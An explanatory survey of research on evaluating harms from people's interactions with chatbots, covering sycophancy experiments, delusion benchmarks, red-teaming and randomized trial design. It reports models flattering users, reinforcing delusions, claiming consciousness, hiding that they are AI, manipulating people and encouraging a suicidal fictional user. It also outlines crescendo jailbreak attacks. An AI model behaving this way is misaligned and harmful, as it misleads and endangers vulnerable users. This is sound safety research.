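# Evaluating harms that arise when people interact with chatbots

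## What is a harm that arises from the interaction?

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned how to continue a conversation from large amounts of text. Developers usually check a model's safety by sending it prompts and scoring its responses. This procedure misses some harms because they depend on what the user tells the chatbot, how the user interprets the answer and what the user then does. Researchers call these interaction harms, and must study people using a chatbot as well as the chatbot itself to find them.

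*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which online participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even. In one arm, the chatbot was instructed to choose further examples that fitted the participant's guess. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", for instance, the chatbot might offer 8-10-12. That reply is true, polite and on topic, so a filter for abuse, dangerous instructions or false statements would let it through. But the participant takes it as confirmation of a wrong guess, and after a few such rounds can believe that guess more firmly than at the start, even though every example was correct. An example such as 2-8-14 would have shown that the guess was wrong, because it follows the rule without increasing by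 2.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with the same structure as the number puzzle but higher stakes. Someone talks to an AI companion every day for weeks or months, and their decisions and emotional state begin to change, even though each reply passes a standard safety evaluation.

An interaction harm depends on the exchange between a user and an AI system. It occurs in the *dyad*, the pair made up of one person and one AI system, and evaluators cannot identify it from the system's outputs alone. They can, however, find an output harm, such as a slur or a false statement about a drug, by reading what the system produced.

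Ibrahim and colleagues derive the features of interaction harms from their criticisms of current tests, which mostly score single replies, assume one universal user and examine only the text. The first feature is that the harm builds up over turns. It can be compositional, when a pattern that looks benign in any one reply becomes worrying as it recurs, or emergent, when the behaviour appears only after several turns. For instance, a model's expressions of selfhood or emotion appear disproportionately late in a conversation.

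The harm also varies with the user. Advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. Users affect what the model writes as well. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which models' refusals of dangerous requests varied with the user's apparent identity, and in which models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

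The harm is the effect on the person, so an evaluator who finds manipulative language in a reply still does not know whether it influenced anyone's decision.

Only the last of these features seems indispensable. Harm typically builds up over time in cases of companionship and dependence, but the median participant finished the number puzzle in under six minutes, which left little time for harm to build up. A conversation about a medical problem can go wrong in the first message if the user leaves out an important symptom.

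### Whose harm, and who meant it

Ibrahim and colleagues sort harmful scenarios by what the user is trying to do and who gets hurt.

| Category | What happens | Who is harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user sets out to hurt someone with the model's help | Other people | Planning a biological attack |
| Unintended harm, personal | The user comes to harm through using the model | The user | Relying on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and putting off professional help |
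| Unintended harm, external | The user hurts someone without meaning to | Other people | Trusting a biased judgement and making a discriminatory hiring decision |

The user's beliefs and decisions matter most in the two unintended categories. The person who puts off seeing a therapist has come to believe that the chatbot is support enough, and the recruiter has come to believe that one candidate is weaker. In both cases, the user acts on what the model wrote. In misuse, the user has usually decided what to do before opening the chat window, and what the model enables them to do depends on both the user and the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on misuse, proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person and an AI system can accomplish together.

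The scheme classifies harms by the user's intentions and doesn't account for the intentions of whoever set up the chatbot. If a company instructs its chatbot to steer customers towards a bad investment, the result falls under "unintended harm" to the user, even though the company intended it. The scheme therefore needs a further distinction to cover manipulation.

### Process harm and outcome harm

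That distinction comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written by a team mostly from Google DeepMind. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making.

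*Process harm* is the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, such as by bypassing their reasoning, whether or not the influence succeeds. *Outcome harm* is a change for the worse in what a person believes or does.

Wrongful persuasion and bad outcomes can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that uses honest argument to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. In another of their examples, the system persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and nobody in the conversation knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Nothing was wrong with the persuasion in either case, but the result was bad. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, give the message "Why are you ignoring me?" as an example of emotional pressure.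 A user who dismisses the message and puts the phone away has suffered no bad outcome, even though the system used guilt to pressure them.

It is debatable whether a failed attempt at manipulation counts as a harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always creates process harm, because it fails to respect a person's capacity to deliberate and actively tries to subvert it. This follows a common view in philosophy that manipulation is wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. A manipulative message that the person ignores is better described as a wrong than as a harm, but a developer would want to know about such messages even if they never worked. Akbulut and colleagues set a higher bar for outcome harm, which requires that the attempt change the person's belief or behaviour in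 a way that runs against the person's own interest.

An evaluator can look for process harm, such as manipulative tactics, in a transcript, whereas finding outcome harm requires a person to measure. But process harm also depends on the audience. El-Sayed and colleagues write that rational persuasion has to take its audience into account, and that an argument in technical language the listener cannot follow is manipulation in disguise, so a paragraph that informs a pharmacist may manipulate a patient. They also concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

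### How the harm comes about

Experiments have focused on a few mechanisms. One is lost information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), users described the symptoms incompletely, and the chatbot's correct suggestions often didn't make it into the users' final answers. Overreliance is following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. In circular confirmation, as in the number puzzle, the chatbot selects evidence to fit the user's guess, and the user counts it as independent support. Manipulation bypasses the user's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. In slow mutual reinforcement, the user and chatbot adopt and strengthen each other's distorted beliefs over many exchanges.

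Circular confirmation doesn't require a gullible user. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational reasoner goes astray if they assume that the chatbot draws its examples impartially. Lost information can cause harm even when the chatbot does nothing wrong, since it can give a sensible answer based on only part of the story.

Harm from slow reinforcement is the hardest to trace to a single moment. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) reviews work on long-running relationships with chatbots and reports the term "harm creep" for harms that emerge gradually as the relationship intensifies. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that existing safety frameworks treat emotional harms narrowly or ignore them, and that cumulative effects of this kind need their own frameworks.

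### Is any harm from text not relational?

A sceptic could object that the category is meaningless because it covers every harm. Text has no effect until somebody reads it. Alberts and colleagues come close to this position when they reject the view that harm resides in language itself. Friends use insults as endearments, and a fitness app's cheerful "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" can sting. False statements don't seem harmful by themselves either. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out that testing a model can show how readily it produces factual errors. But whether those errors deceive anyone may depend on who uses the system, in what context, and how clearly the application labels its content.

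Whether a reply causes harm can depend on what the user already believes. This matters little when a chatbot tells someone that a toxic plant is edible. Almost anyone who acts on that reply will be poisoned, and an evaluator can predict this from the text and a fact about the plant. The reply 8-10-12, though true, has different effects on different users. It entrenches the error of the participant who guessed "increases by 2", but it would help a participant who guessed that the second number is double the first, because it refutes that guess. An evaluator cannot tell from this reply alone whether it will harm or help, and also needs to know what the user believed before receiving it.

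At the other end, the model causes the harm alone. It may leak private images from its training data, including images of people who have never used it, or it may falsely report that it has finished a task. The victim's beliefs and habits of reasoning contribute almost nothing to these failures.

Most cases fall between these extremes, and they differ in how much an evaluator must know about the user to predict the harm. There is no natural threshold at which this dependence on the user turns an output harm into an interaction harm. Even the harm from the toxic plant advice depends partly on the user, because a botanist would reject the advice and a cautious user would look it up. It also depends on how much the user trusts the system. Alberts and colleagues note that people are more likely to believe a system that is right 99 per cent of the time than a less accurate one, so a good record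 can make a remaining mistake more dangerous.

Weidinger and colleagues likewise describe the boundaries between kinds of evaluation as gradual. A tester who tries to make a model misbehave is measuring the model, but someone watching the tester also learns how hard it would be for a malicious user to do the same.

### Where the idea came from

Long before the chatbots that worry researchers now, people were already treating machines as social partners. In the 1990s, research in human-computer interaction known as Computers Are Social Actors found that people apply ordinary human norms to computers even when the machines offer barely any human-like cues. Participants in one early study rated a computer's performance more highly in its presence than in its absence, much as people might do to spare a colleague's feelings.

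Work on language models combined this tradition with benchmarking. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) collected 1,015 records of people working with language models on five kinds of task, from answering questions to social dialogue. Models that performed better without a user did not always perform better with one. The study focused on how well people and models worked together, and researchers extended the argument to harm the following year.

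In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating safety at three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on wider systems such as the economy. They borrowed the reasoning from safety engineers, who had learned that testing every component of a complex system separately does not establish that the whole is safe. The middle layer, which they called human interaction evaluation, covers effects on a system's users and the performance of the "human–AI dyad".

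In January 2024, Alberts and colleagues proposed "interactional ethics", an ethical vocabulary for describing how a system treats a person in a situation or over the course of a relationship. It covers direct offence, harmful influence on what the user does, and small slights that add up.

Later in 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues joined these strands in a proposal for "human interaction evaluations" of the harms and risks of language models. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, the version published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, takes interactional ethics as its frame and calls the evaluations "interactive". Under the latest revision, an automated test can qualify if a simulated user, a language model playing the part of a person, adapts realistically as the conversation goes on.

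In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) repeat the distinction between compositional and emergent behaviour and build a large public benchmark around six-turn conversations. One language model plays the user in every conversation, and another scores the result. The scores describe how chatbots behave over several turns, so any change in a real person still has to be inferred from that behaviour.

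## What do benchmarks and red-teaming measure, and what do they miss?

Model-centred evaluations score what a model writes, so the effect on the reader has to be inferred. The main kinds are benchmarks and red-teaming, and ImpactBench is one of many such tests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. In a single-turn benchmark, the tester sends the model one message, records one reply and starts a new conversation for the next message. Researchers or paid online workers usually write the messages, though some teams take them from archives of real chats. Testers may score the replies using an answer key, a panel of human raters or an *LLM judge*, a second language model that grades each reply against written instructions. The model's score is often the percentage of replies that fail, for instance by flattering the user.

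A multi-turn benchmark also needs a source for the user's messages, and the simplest is a script. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages were written as if by a man gradually moving from odd experiences into psychosis. Trained psychology students rated how far each reply treated the messages as signs of illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating them that way on day 3, and four models never did. A script gives every model the same messages, but those messages can't respond to what the model writes. A simulated user can respond, but then every conversation is different. Testers can also replay a recorded conversation up to some point and score only the model's next reply. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, did this with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people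 who reported psychological harm from using chatbots.

In red-teaming, a person or program tries message after message until a model does something it shouldn't, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a "crescendo" attack, the tester opens with harmless questions and escalates in small steps, each building on the model's previous answer. A single success counts as a finding. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that safety tests with human testers or several turns are often red-teaming exercises, which assume a malicious user. The tester stands in for an attacker, and these tests don't measure how the conversation affects the tester.

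A dyadic study, which examines the dyad rather than the model alone, measures exactly that. The costs and times in this comparison are rough.

| | Single-turn benchmark | Multi-turn benchmark | Red-teaming | Dyadic study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One reply | A conversation, or each reply within it | A successful attack | One person with one AI system |
| Source of the inputs | Researchers, online workers or past chats | A script, a simulated user or a replayed transcript | Testers or software hunting for failures | Participants, in their own words |
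| Assumed intent of the user | Usually ordinary | Ordinary or vulnerable, as the designer decides | Usually malicious | The participant's own |
| Outcome measured | How often replies break a rule | How often they do so, and when | Whether anyone can trigger a failure, and how easily | Change in beliefs, decisions or feelings, compared with a control group |
| Cost | Low | Low, unless people do the grading | Low for software, high for expert testers | High |
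| Speed | Hours | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Repeatability | High while the model stays the same | High with a script, lower with a simulated user | Low for the search, high for attacks already found | Moderate, since each repeat needs new people |

### Safe for which user?

A judge who doesn't know who asked the question has to score the reply for an imagined average person. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for health and financial advice. They put common questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked professionals in the two fields to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for a client whose profile it received.

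Kempermann and colleagues report safety scores for models' answers on a scale where 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers averaged between 4.6 and 5.1 for the generic user, depending on the model and the field, but the same answers averaged between 2.8 and 3.2 for highly vulnerable users. In their example, a model's tips for getting in shape before a big event suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

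No human rated the answers, and the team did not check the judge's scores against those of clinicians or financial advisers. The judge does not seem to mark down every answer when it is given a client's profile, because the scores for clients of low vulnerability, at 5.1 to 5.8, were higher than the generic ones. It may still score answers too harshly when a profile shows signs of illness or debt, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the size of the two-point drop.

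The team tested whether users could close the gap themselves by telling the chatbot more. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, choosing either the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safe advice or those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap. Benchmark designers therefore can't rely on realistic questions alone and have to give the judge a profile as well. A profile is easy to add, but designers can't tell from it whether the 17-year-old would follow the advice.

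### The model and the app

Most testers reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts and collect replies. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study based at Princeton University, compared the two routes for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

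A language model called Kimi K2 played a trusting, suggestible user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, 14 for each combination of model and route. The topics included manic episodes, vaccine conspiracies and AI consciousness. In the website conversations, research assistants pasted every message into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for positive ones, such as pushing back. They scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and added up the scores.

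GPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of negative behaviour per turn through the API but 7.4 on the website, where it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. Testing only the API would have made the product look worse than it was. GPT-5 scored slightly worse on the website (2.26) than through the API (1.95), but a gap that small could easily be chance, given 14 conversations per condition and graders who agreed only moderately. The GPT-4o result is more reliable. These figures don't provide a fixed correction for converting API scores into app scores.

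The API results were also unstable over time. Kirgis and colleagues took their method from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark that had tested the same GPT-5 channel in August 2025 with the same 14 opening messages. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones about tenfold. By October, positive behaviours outweighed negative ones by a similar factor. OpenAI says this channel points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so a score published under that name may describe a different model from the one people use a few weeks later.

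### What a long history does to the replies

Single-turn tests, and many multi-turn ones, stop long before the point where the most alarming reported cases went wrong. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested five models on the same long history of a delusional conversation. To create that history, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit a simulated reality.

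The team gave each model none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all 116, presenting the chatbot's half as the model's own earlier replies. They then added one of 16 test messages, such as one in which Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. Human coders, who did not know which model had written which reply, rated the replies from 0 to 3 on several risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and several protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

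GPT-4o's average risk rating rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. When asked about consciousness, it denied having any if there was no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" after the full history. Gemini 3 Pro's rating rose similarly, from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast started at 1.65, so its rating had less room to rise.

The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk rating fell from 0.33 to 0.04 by turn 50, as its replies began to treat Lee's earlier messages as warning signs, and Claude Opus 4.5 also became more protective. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 grew from 0.44 points with no history to 1.46 after 50 turns. A short test would have ranked these two correctly but badly understated the difference between them.

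The evidence comes from one invented conversation, with a single reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message. Each model also had to continue from another model's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 might never have become Anima if it had been talking to Lee from the start, so the ratings measure how a model handles a bad history, not how often it would create one.

Tests on real transcripts are less reassuring about newer models. When Moore and colleagues placed 350 earlier messages before their excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. GPT-5.2 had improved with Lee's history, but a successor, GPT-5.4, showed more delusion-linked behaviour as the context grew. This may be because the signs in Lee's story are obvious by turn 50, whereas those in real conversations may be fainter. Either way, the safer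 models' gains in the Lee test may not carry over to other conversations.

An average over a long conversation can also hide when a behavior occurs. In the Princeton audit, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred website users to help at nearly the same average rate, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose to a peak near the end.

### A benchmark for flattery and false intimacy

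Newer benchmarks test for social behaviour that a filter for toxic or illegal content would not catch. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) based *EUDAIMONIA* on a code of conduct they wrote with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about being a machine, protect people's relationships with one another and avoid prolonging conversations for their own sake. The benchmark turns the code into nine requirements. A reply fails if, for example, it invents a personal life for the chatbot, praises the user unprompted or offers the chatbot as a replacement for human company.

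The team searched 1.4 million English prompts from WildChat, a public archive of real ChatGPT conversations, and kept 322 opening messages. Language models rewrote other messages from the archive to produce 647 more. Claude Opus 4.6 judges responses to these 969 messages using 3,147 checks. Replacing it with a judge from another company barely changed the ranking of models.

Of 26 models, Grok 4.7 failed the fewest checks, at 13.8 per cent. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, failed 67.3 per cent. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 per cent, although both scored higher than Grok 4.7 on general ability. Across all the models, one of the most common failures was not disclosing that the chatbot is an AI when the user seemed to think it was a person.

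These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they are much higher than the rates an ordinary user would see, because the team selected messages that had already provoked a violation from an earlier model. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, which they keep private so that developers can't tune a model to them. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still came first and second, with failure rates of 20.1 and 24.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from fifth place to 11th, largely because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech more often in later turns.

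Benchmarks can now use real users' messages, test more than the start of a conversation and check for false intimacy, but no user reads the chatbot's replies during the test. Huang and colleagues write that a violation indicates behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not demonstrated harm to a user.

### Why test the model alone?

The most obvious reason is the time and money required. Nicholls and colleagues collected all 200 of their replies through an API in one day. The Princeton team completed 28 conversations on the ChatGPT website by pasting in messages by hand, and even they didn't have to recruit or pay human users.

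Because these tests are cheap to run, researchers can repeat them, which matters when companies change their models without notice. Researchers noticed the reversal in GPT-5's behaviour between August and October because they could run the same 14 openings again. By the time a six-month trial ends, the chatbot it tested may no longer be available. Repeated tests also show when a new model improves overall but gets worse in one respect. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer EUDAIMONIA checks than Opus 4.7, but the rate at which it failed to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

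Every model receives the same input, so if their replies differ consistently, the tester can attribute the difference to the models. In a live conversation, the user's messages change in response to the chatbot's, so it is harder to separate the chatbot's influence from the user's.

Some tests would be unethical to run on real people. In one message, Lee, a fictional user, describes suicide in veiled terms as a transformation. Grok 4.1 Fast's reply encouraged him, as did four of the five further replies that the researchers generated as a check. No researcher could responsibly show such replies to a suicidal volunteer. The study needed no ethics review because it had no participants.

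Model-centred tests can also focus on people a trial would rarely recruit. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 users would include, on average, fewer than one such person, whereas every conversation in a benchmark can focus on such a case.

The last argument is that developers have more control over their models than over their users. They can retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions or hold back its release, but they can do little to make users less lonely or more sceptical. A failed check identifies a particular reply that engineers can work on, whereas if participants in a dyadic study end up with worse beliefs, someone still has to find out which replies were responsible. If a model never encourages users to stop taking medication, it can't harm them in that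 way, however vulnerable they are.

This last argument is strongest when the danger is visible in the text. It doesn't cover a reply like 8-10-12 in the number puzzle. Finding out whether models with better scores do less harm to the people who use them requires data from those people.

### The worst case and the average

Red-teaming shares most of these advantages, but it measures something different from a trial with ordinary users. In misuse, the attacker chooses the message. A single prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon is enough, even if almost nobody else would type it, because the attacker can reuse it and share it. With unintended harm, nobody is searching for the failure, so the risk depends on how often ordinary people run into it and what it does to them.

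Suppose one conversation in 100,000 ends with a chatbot endorsing a dangerous plan. A skilled red team might find the failure in an afternoon. An experiment in which 2,000 people each have one conversation would have about a 2 per cent chance of including such a conversation. Now suppose a chatbot leaves nearly every user slightly more confident in a mistaken belief. An experiment with a control group could detect the shift, but the red team might read every transcript and find no reply worth reporting.

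A successful attack does not show how common a harm is. Conversely, an average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a few people, or harm to some users that is offset by benefits to others.

Tests like Lee's combine the two approaches. Nicholls and colleagues built his conversation to escalate gradually, much as a crescendo attack does, although Lee isn't trying to bypass the model's safeguards. They suggest that a long delusional conversation may weaken those safeguards by the same mechanism, whatever the user intends. Huang and colleagues describe related work in which researchers trained a model to write realistic messages that bring out rare behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have a human body. This kind of search can find failures that an ordinary user might encounter by accident. Researchers still need records of real conversations to estimate how many users encounter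 them, and study participants to measure what happens to users afterwards.

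## How is a study of people using a chatbot designed?

A study that measures what happens to users begins with a guess about how a harm comes about. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend writing out that guess as a causal path, in which properties of the model shape how it behaves in conversation, and that behaviour changes what users think, feel or do. For example, training that rewards agreeable replies might lead a chatbot to mostly back the user's first idea, which makes the user more confident in that idea and leads to a worse decision. Researchers then know to vary the replies and measure users' confidence and decisions. If the decisions stay the same, researchers can use the path to check whether the chatbot failed to give one-sided replies or users ignored them.

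In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a path of this kind on 1,510 Americans. Their experiment shows the usual steps in order.

**Choosing the task.** Conlon and Schwardmann had each participant make ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or what a company would earn. They used nearly all of an earlier study's tasks, so they couldn't pick the ones most likely to show an effect. With written tasks, everyone faces the same problems, and some of the problems have a correct answer. Participants can instead bring a problem of their own, such as a quarrel with a friend. They care more about it and know details that a written scenario leaves out, so the study more closely resembles real use (it has greater ecological validity). But nobody can mark the answer right or wrong, and the results vary more because the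 problems differ.

Before reading a chatbot's argument, participants read the task, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning. The researchers needed that last answer to tell whether the argument supported or challenged the participant's view.

Researchers usually set the model's behaviour with a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote one prompt to imitate ordinary consumer chatbots and a second that was identical except that it encouraged the chatbot to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". A model may ignore such instructions, and the experiment could test the effect of extra flattery only if the two versions behaved differently, so the team checked the transcripts. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured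 the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely.

A study that prompts a chatbot to flatter people can measure how flattery affects them, but not how often chatbots flatter without such a prompt. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent their 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models, and found that the ordinary version of their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, says researchers should use one exact model version throughout a study.

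A computer randomly assigns each participant to a chatbot. The groups are then similar on average in age, education, trust in machines and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot must be the cause. If people chose their own chatbot, those who picked a flattering one might have been more sure of themselves to begin with.

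Most studies put each participant in one condition. Conlon and Schwardmann instead had each participant make three or four decisions without a chat and three or four with each version of the chatbot. Comparing the same person's decisions across conditions removes much of the noise, but it only works if the chat for one decision doesn't affect the next decision.

After a conversation of up to four minutes, the researchers measured participants again, asking for their final choice and how sure they were. When a study hides its purpose, the researchers then explain what they were testing and correct anything false. Google DeepMind's manipulation study debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

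### Compared with what?

In a hypothetical study, a chatbot advises people on whether to take out an expensive loan, which is the wrong choice for them. After talking to it, 36 per cent take the loan. Some of them would have taken it anyway, so the researchers need a control group to estimate the chatbot's effect. In this example, they run four control groups at once and get the following invented results.

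| Control group | Share taking the loan | Chatbot's apparent effect | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 30% | +6 points | Consulting the chatbot rather than deciding unaided |
| Static text (a leaflet with the lender's arguments) | 38% | −2 points | Having a conversation rather than reading a sales pitch |
| Usual sources (web search, friends) | 24% | +12 points | Switching to the chatbot from what people do now |
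| Neutral chatbot (a chat about recycling) | 31% | +5 points | What the chatbot said about loans, apart from the effect of chatting at all |

The chatbot is the same in every row, but it looks mildly harmful, slightly protective or very harmful depending on what it is compared with. All four numbers are correct. A regulator who expects people to use the chatbot instead of a search engine needs the third row, while a lender choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet needs the second.

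People with no chatbot also spend less time on the problem, and extra time to think might change people's minds even without advice. To address this, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject such as fluoride or antibiotics in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar control.

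When the control group reads static text, the result depends on how persuasive that text is. The control group in the DeepMind study read one-sided cards. Akbulut and colleagues note that these cards were unusually effective in the health task, which may partly explain why the chatbot looked weaker there. Researchers can also vary the format and the source of the arguments separately. The main experiment in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) had four conditions: participants either read a prepared paragraph or held a live discussion, and the arguments came from either a human or a bot.

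A control group that uses its usual sources gives the most realistic comparison, but it is the hardest to keep free of AI. The Oxford medical trial, for instance, let its control group look things up however they liked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. Researchers can block those tools, but then the group no longer has its usual sources. Its access would be more accurately described as "the web as it was in 2023", which is useful for measuring what AI adds but not for predicting the effect of one more chatbot.

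Comparing two versions of the same chatbot isolates the effect of a single behaviour, such as flattery. It can't show whether either version leaves people better or worse off than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that studies of sycophancy have often lacked a no-chatbot comparison.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is a belief scale. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, or from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation. These scales pick up small shifts and suit almost any topic. But a shift is not necessarily harmful, since someone who moves from 60 to 75 may have learned something true. The shift may also fade by the next day, or never affect what the person does.

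Confidence matters because a chatbot can make someone surer of a wrong answer without changing it, as in the number puzzle. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how certain they were that their best decision lay within a narrow range around the one they had made. A rise in confidence is good if accuracy also rises and bad otherwise. In a task without a right answer, such as deciding how generous to be, researchers can't tell which has happened.

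In incentivised choices, participants' pay depends on their answers. In one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants earned $3 if their estimate of a probability came within five percentage points of the correct one. Payment gives people a reason to think, and answering just to please the researcher can cost them money. But the sums are small, and someone who is careful with $3 may be less careful with a pension, or far more careful.

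Of the outcomes a study can measure, real commitments come closest to behaviour outside the study. Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, recruited 14,779 British adults and tested whether chatbots could persuade them to sign real petitions. Those who agreed went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, but support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

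The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing the petition was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could go unnoticed, so the link may be weak rather than absent. But supplying facts about the issue, one of the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst of the eight at winning signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

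A study that used only a belief scale could therefore misidentify which chatbot is more dangerous. Signatures show that the chatbot influenced people, but not that it harmed them, since someone who signs a petition they agree with has not been harmed. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Researchers studying outcome harm have to say in advance how they will judge whether an action goes against the person's interests.

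### How many people?

In the loan example, the share of people making the harmful choice rose from 30 per cent without a chatbot to 36 per cent with one. Many papers report such a result as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so here they rise from 30/70, or 0.43, to 36/64, or 0.56. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.31. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

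The share of people making the harmful choice rose from 30 to 36 per cent, or six more people in every 100. The choice therefore became 20 per cent more likely, though the odds ratio of 1.31 is easy to misread as a 31 per cent increase. The number of extra cases also depends on the starting rate. For a harm that affects 1 per cent of people without the chatbot, the same odds ratio means about three extra cases per 1,000.

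How many participants would the researchers need? They first choose a significance level, usually 5 per cent, which is the risk they accept of announcing an effect when there is none. They also choose the *power*, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and usually settle for 80 per cent. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two rates, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

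*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The term in square brackets is the variability of yes-or-no answers in the two groups. For rates of 30 and 36 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4404 ÷ 0.0036, or about 960 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

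| What the study should detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 30% to 36% | 960 |
| The same rise, at a stricter significance level of 0.5% | 1,630 |
| A rise from 30% to 33% | 3,760 |
| An effect six points larger in one half of the sample than in the other | 3,800 |
| A rise from 30% to 36% within a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the sample | 9,600 |
| A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

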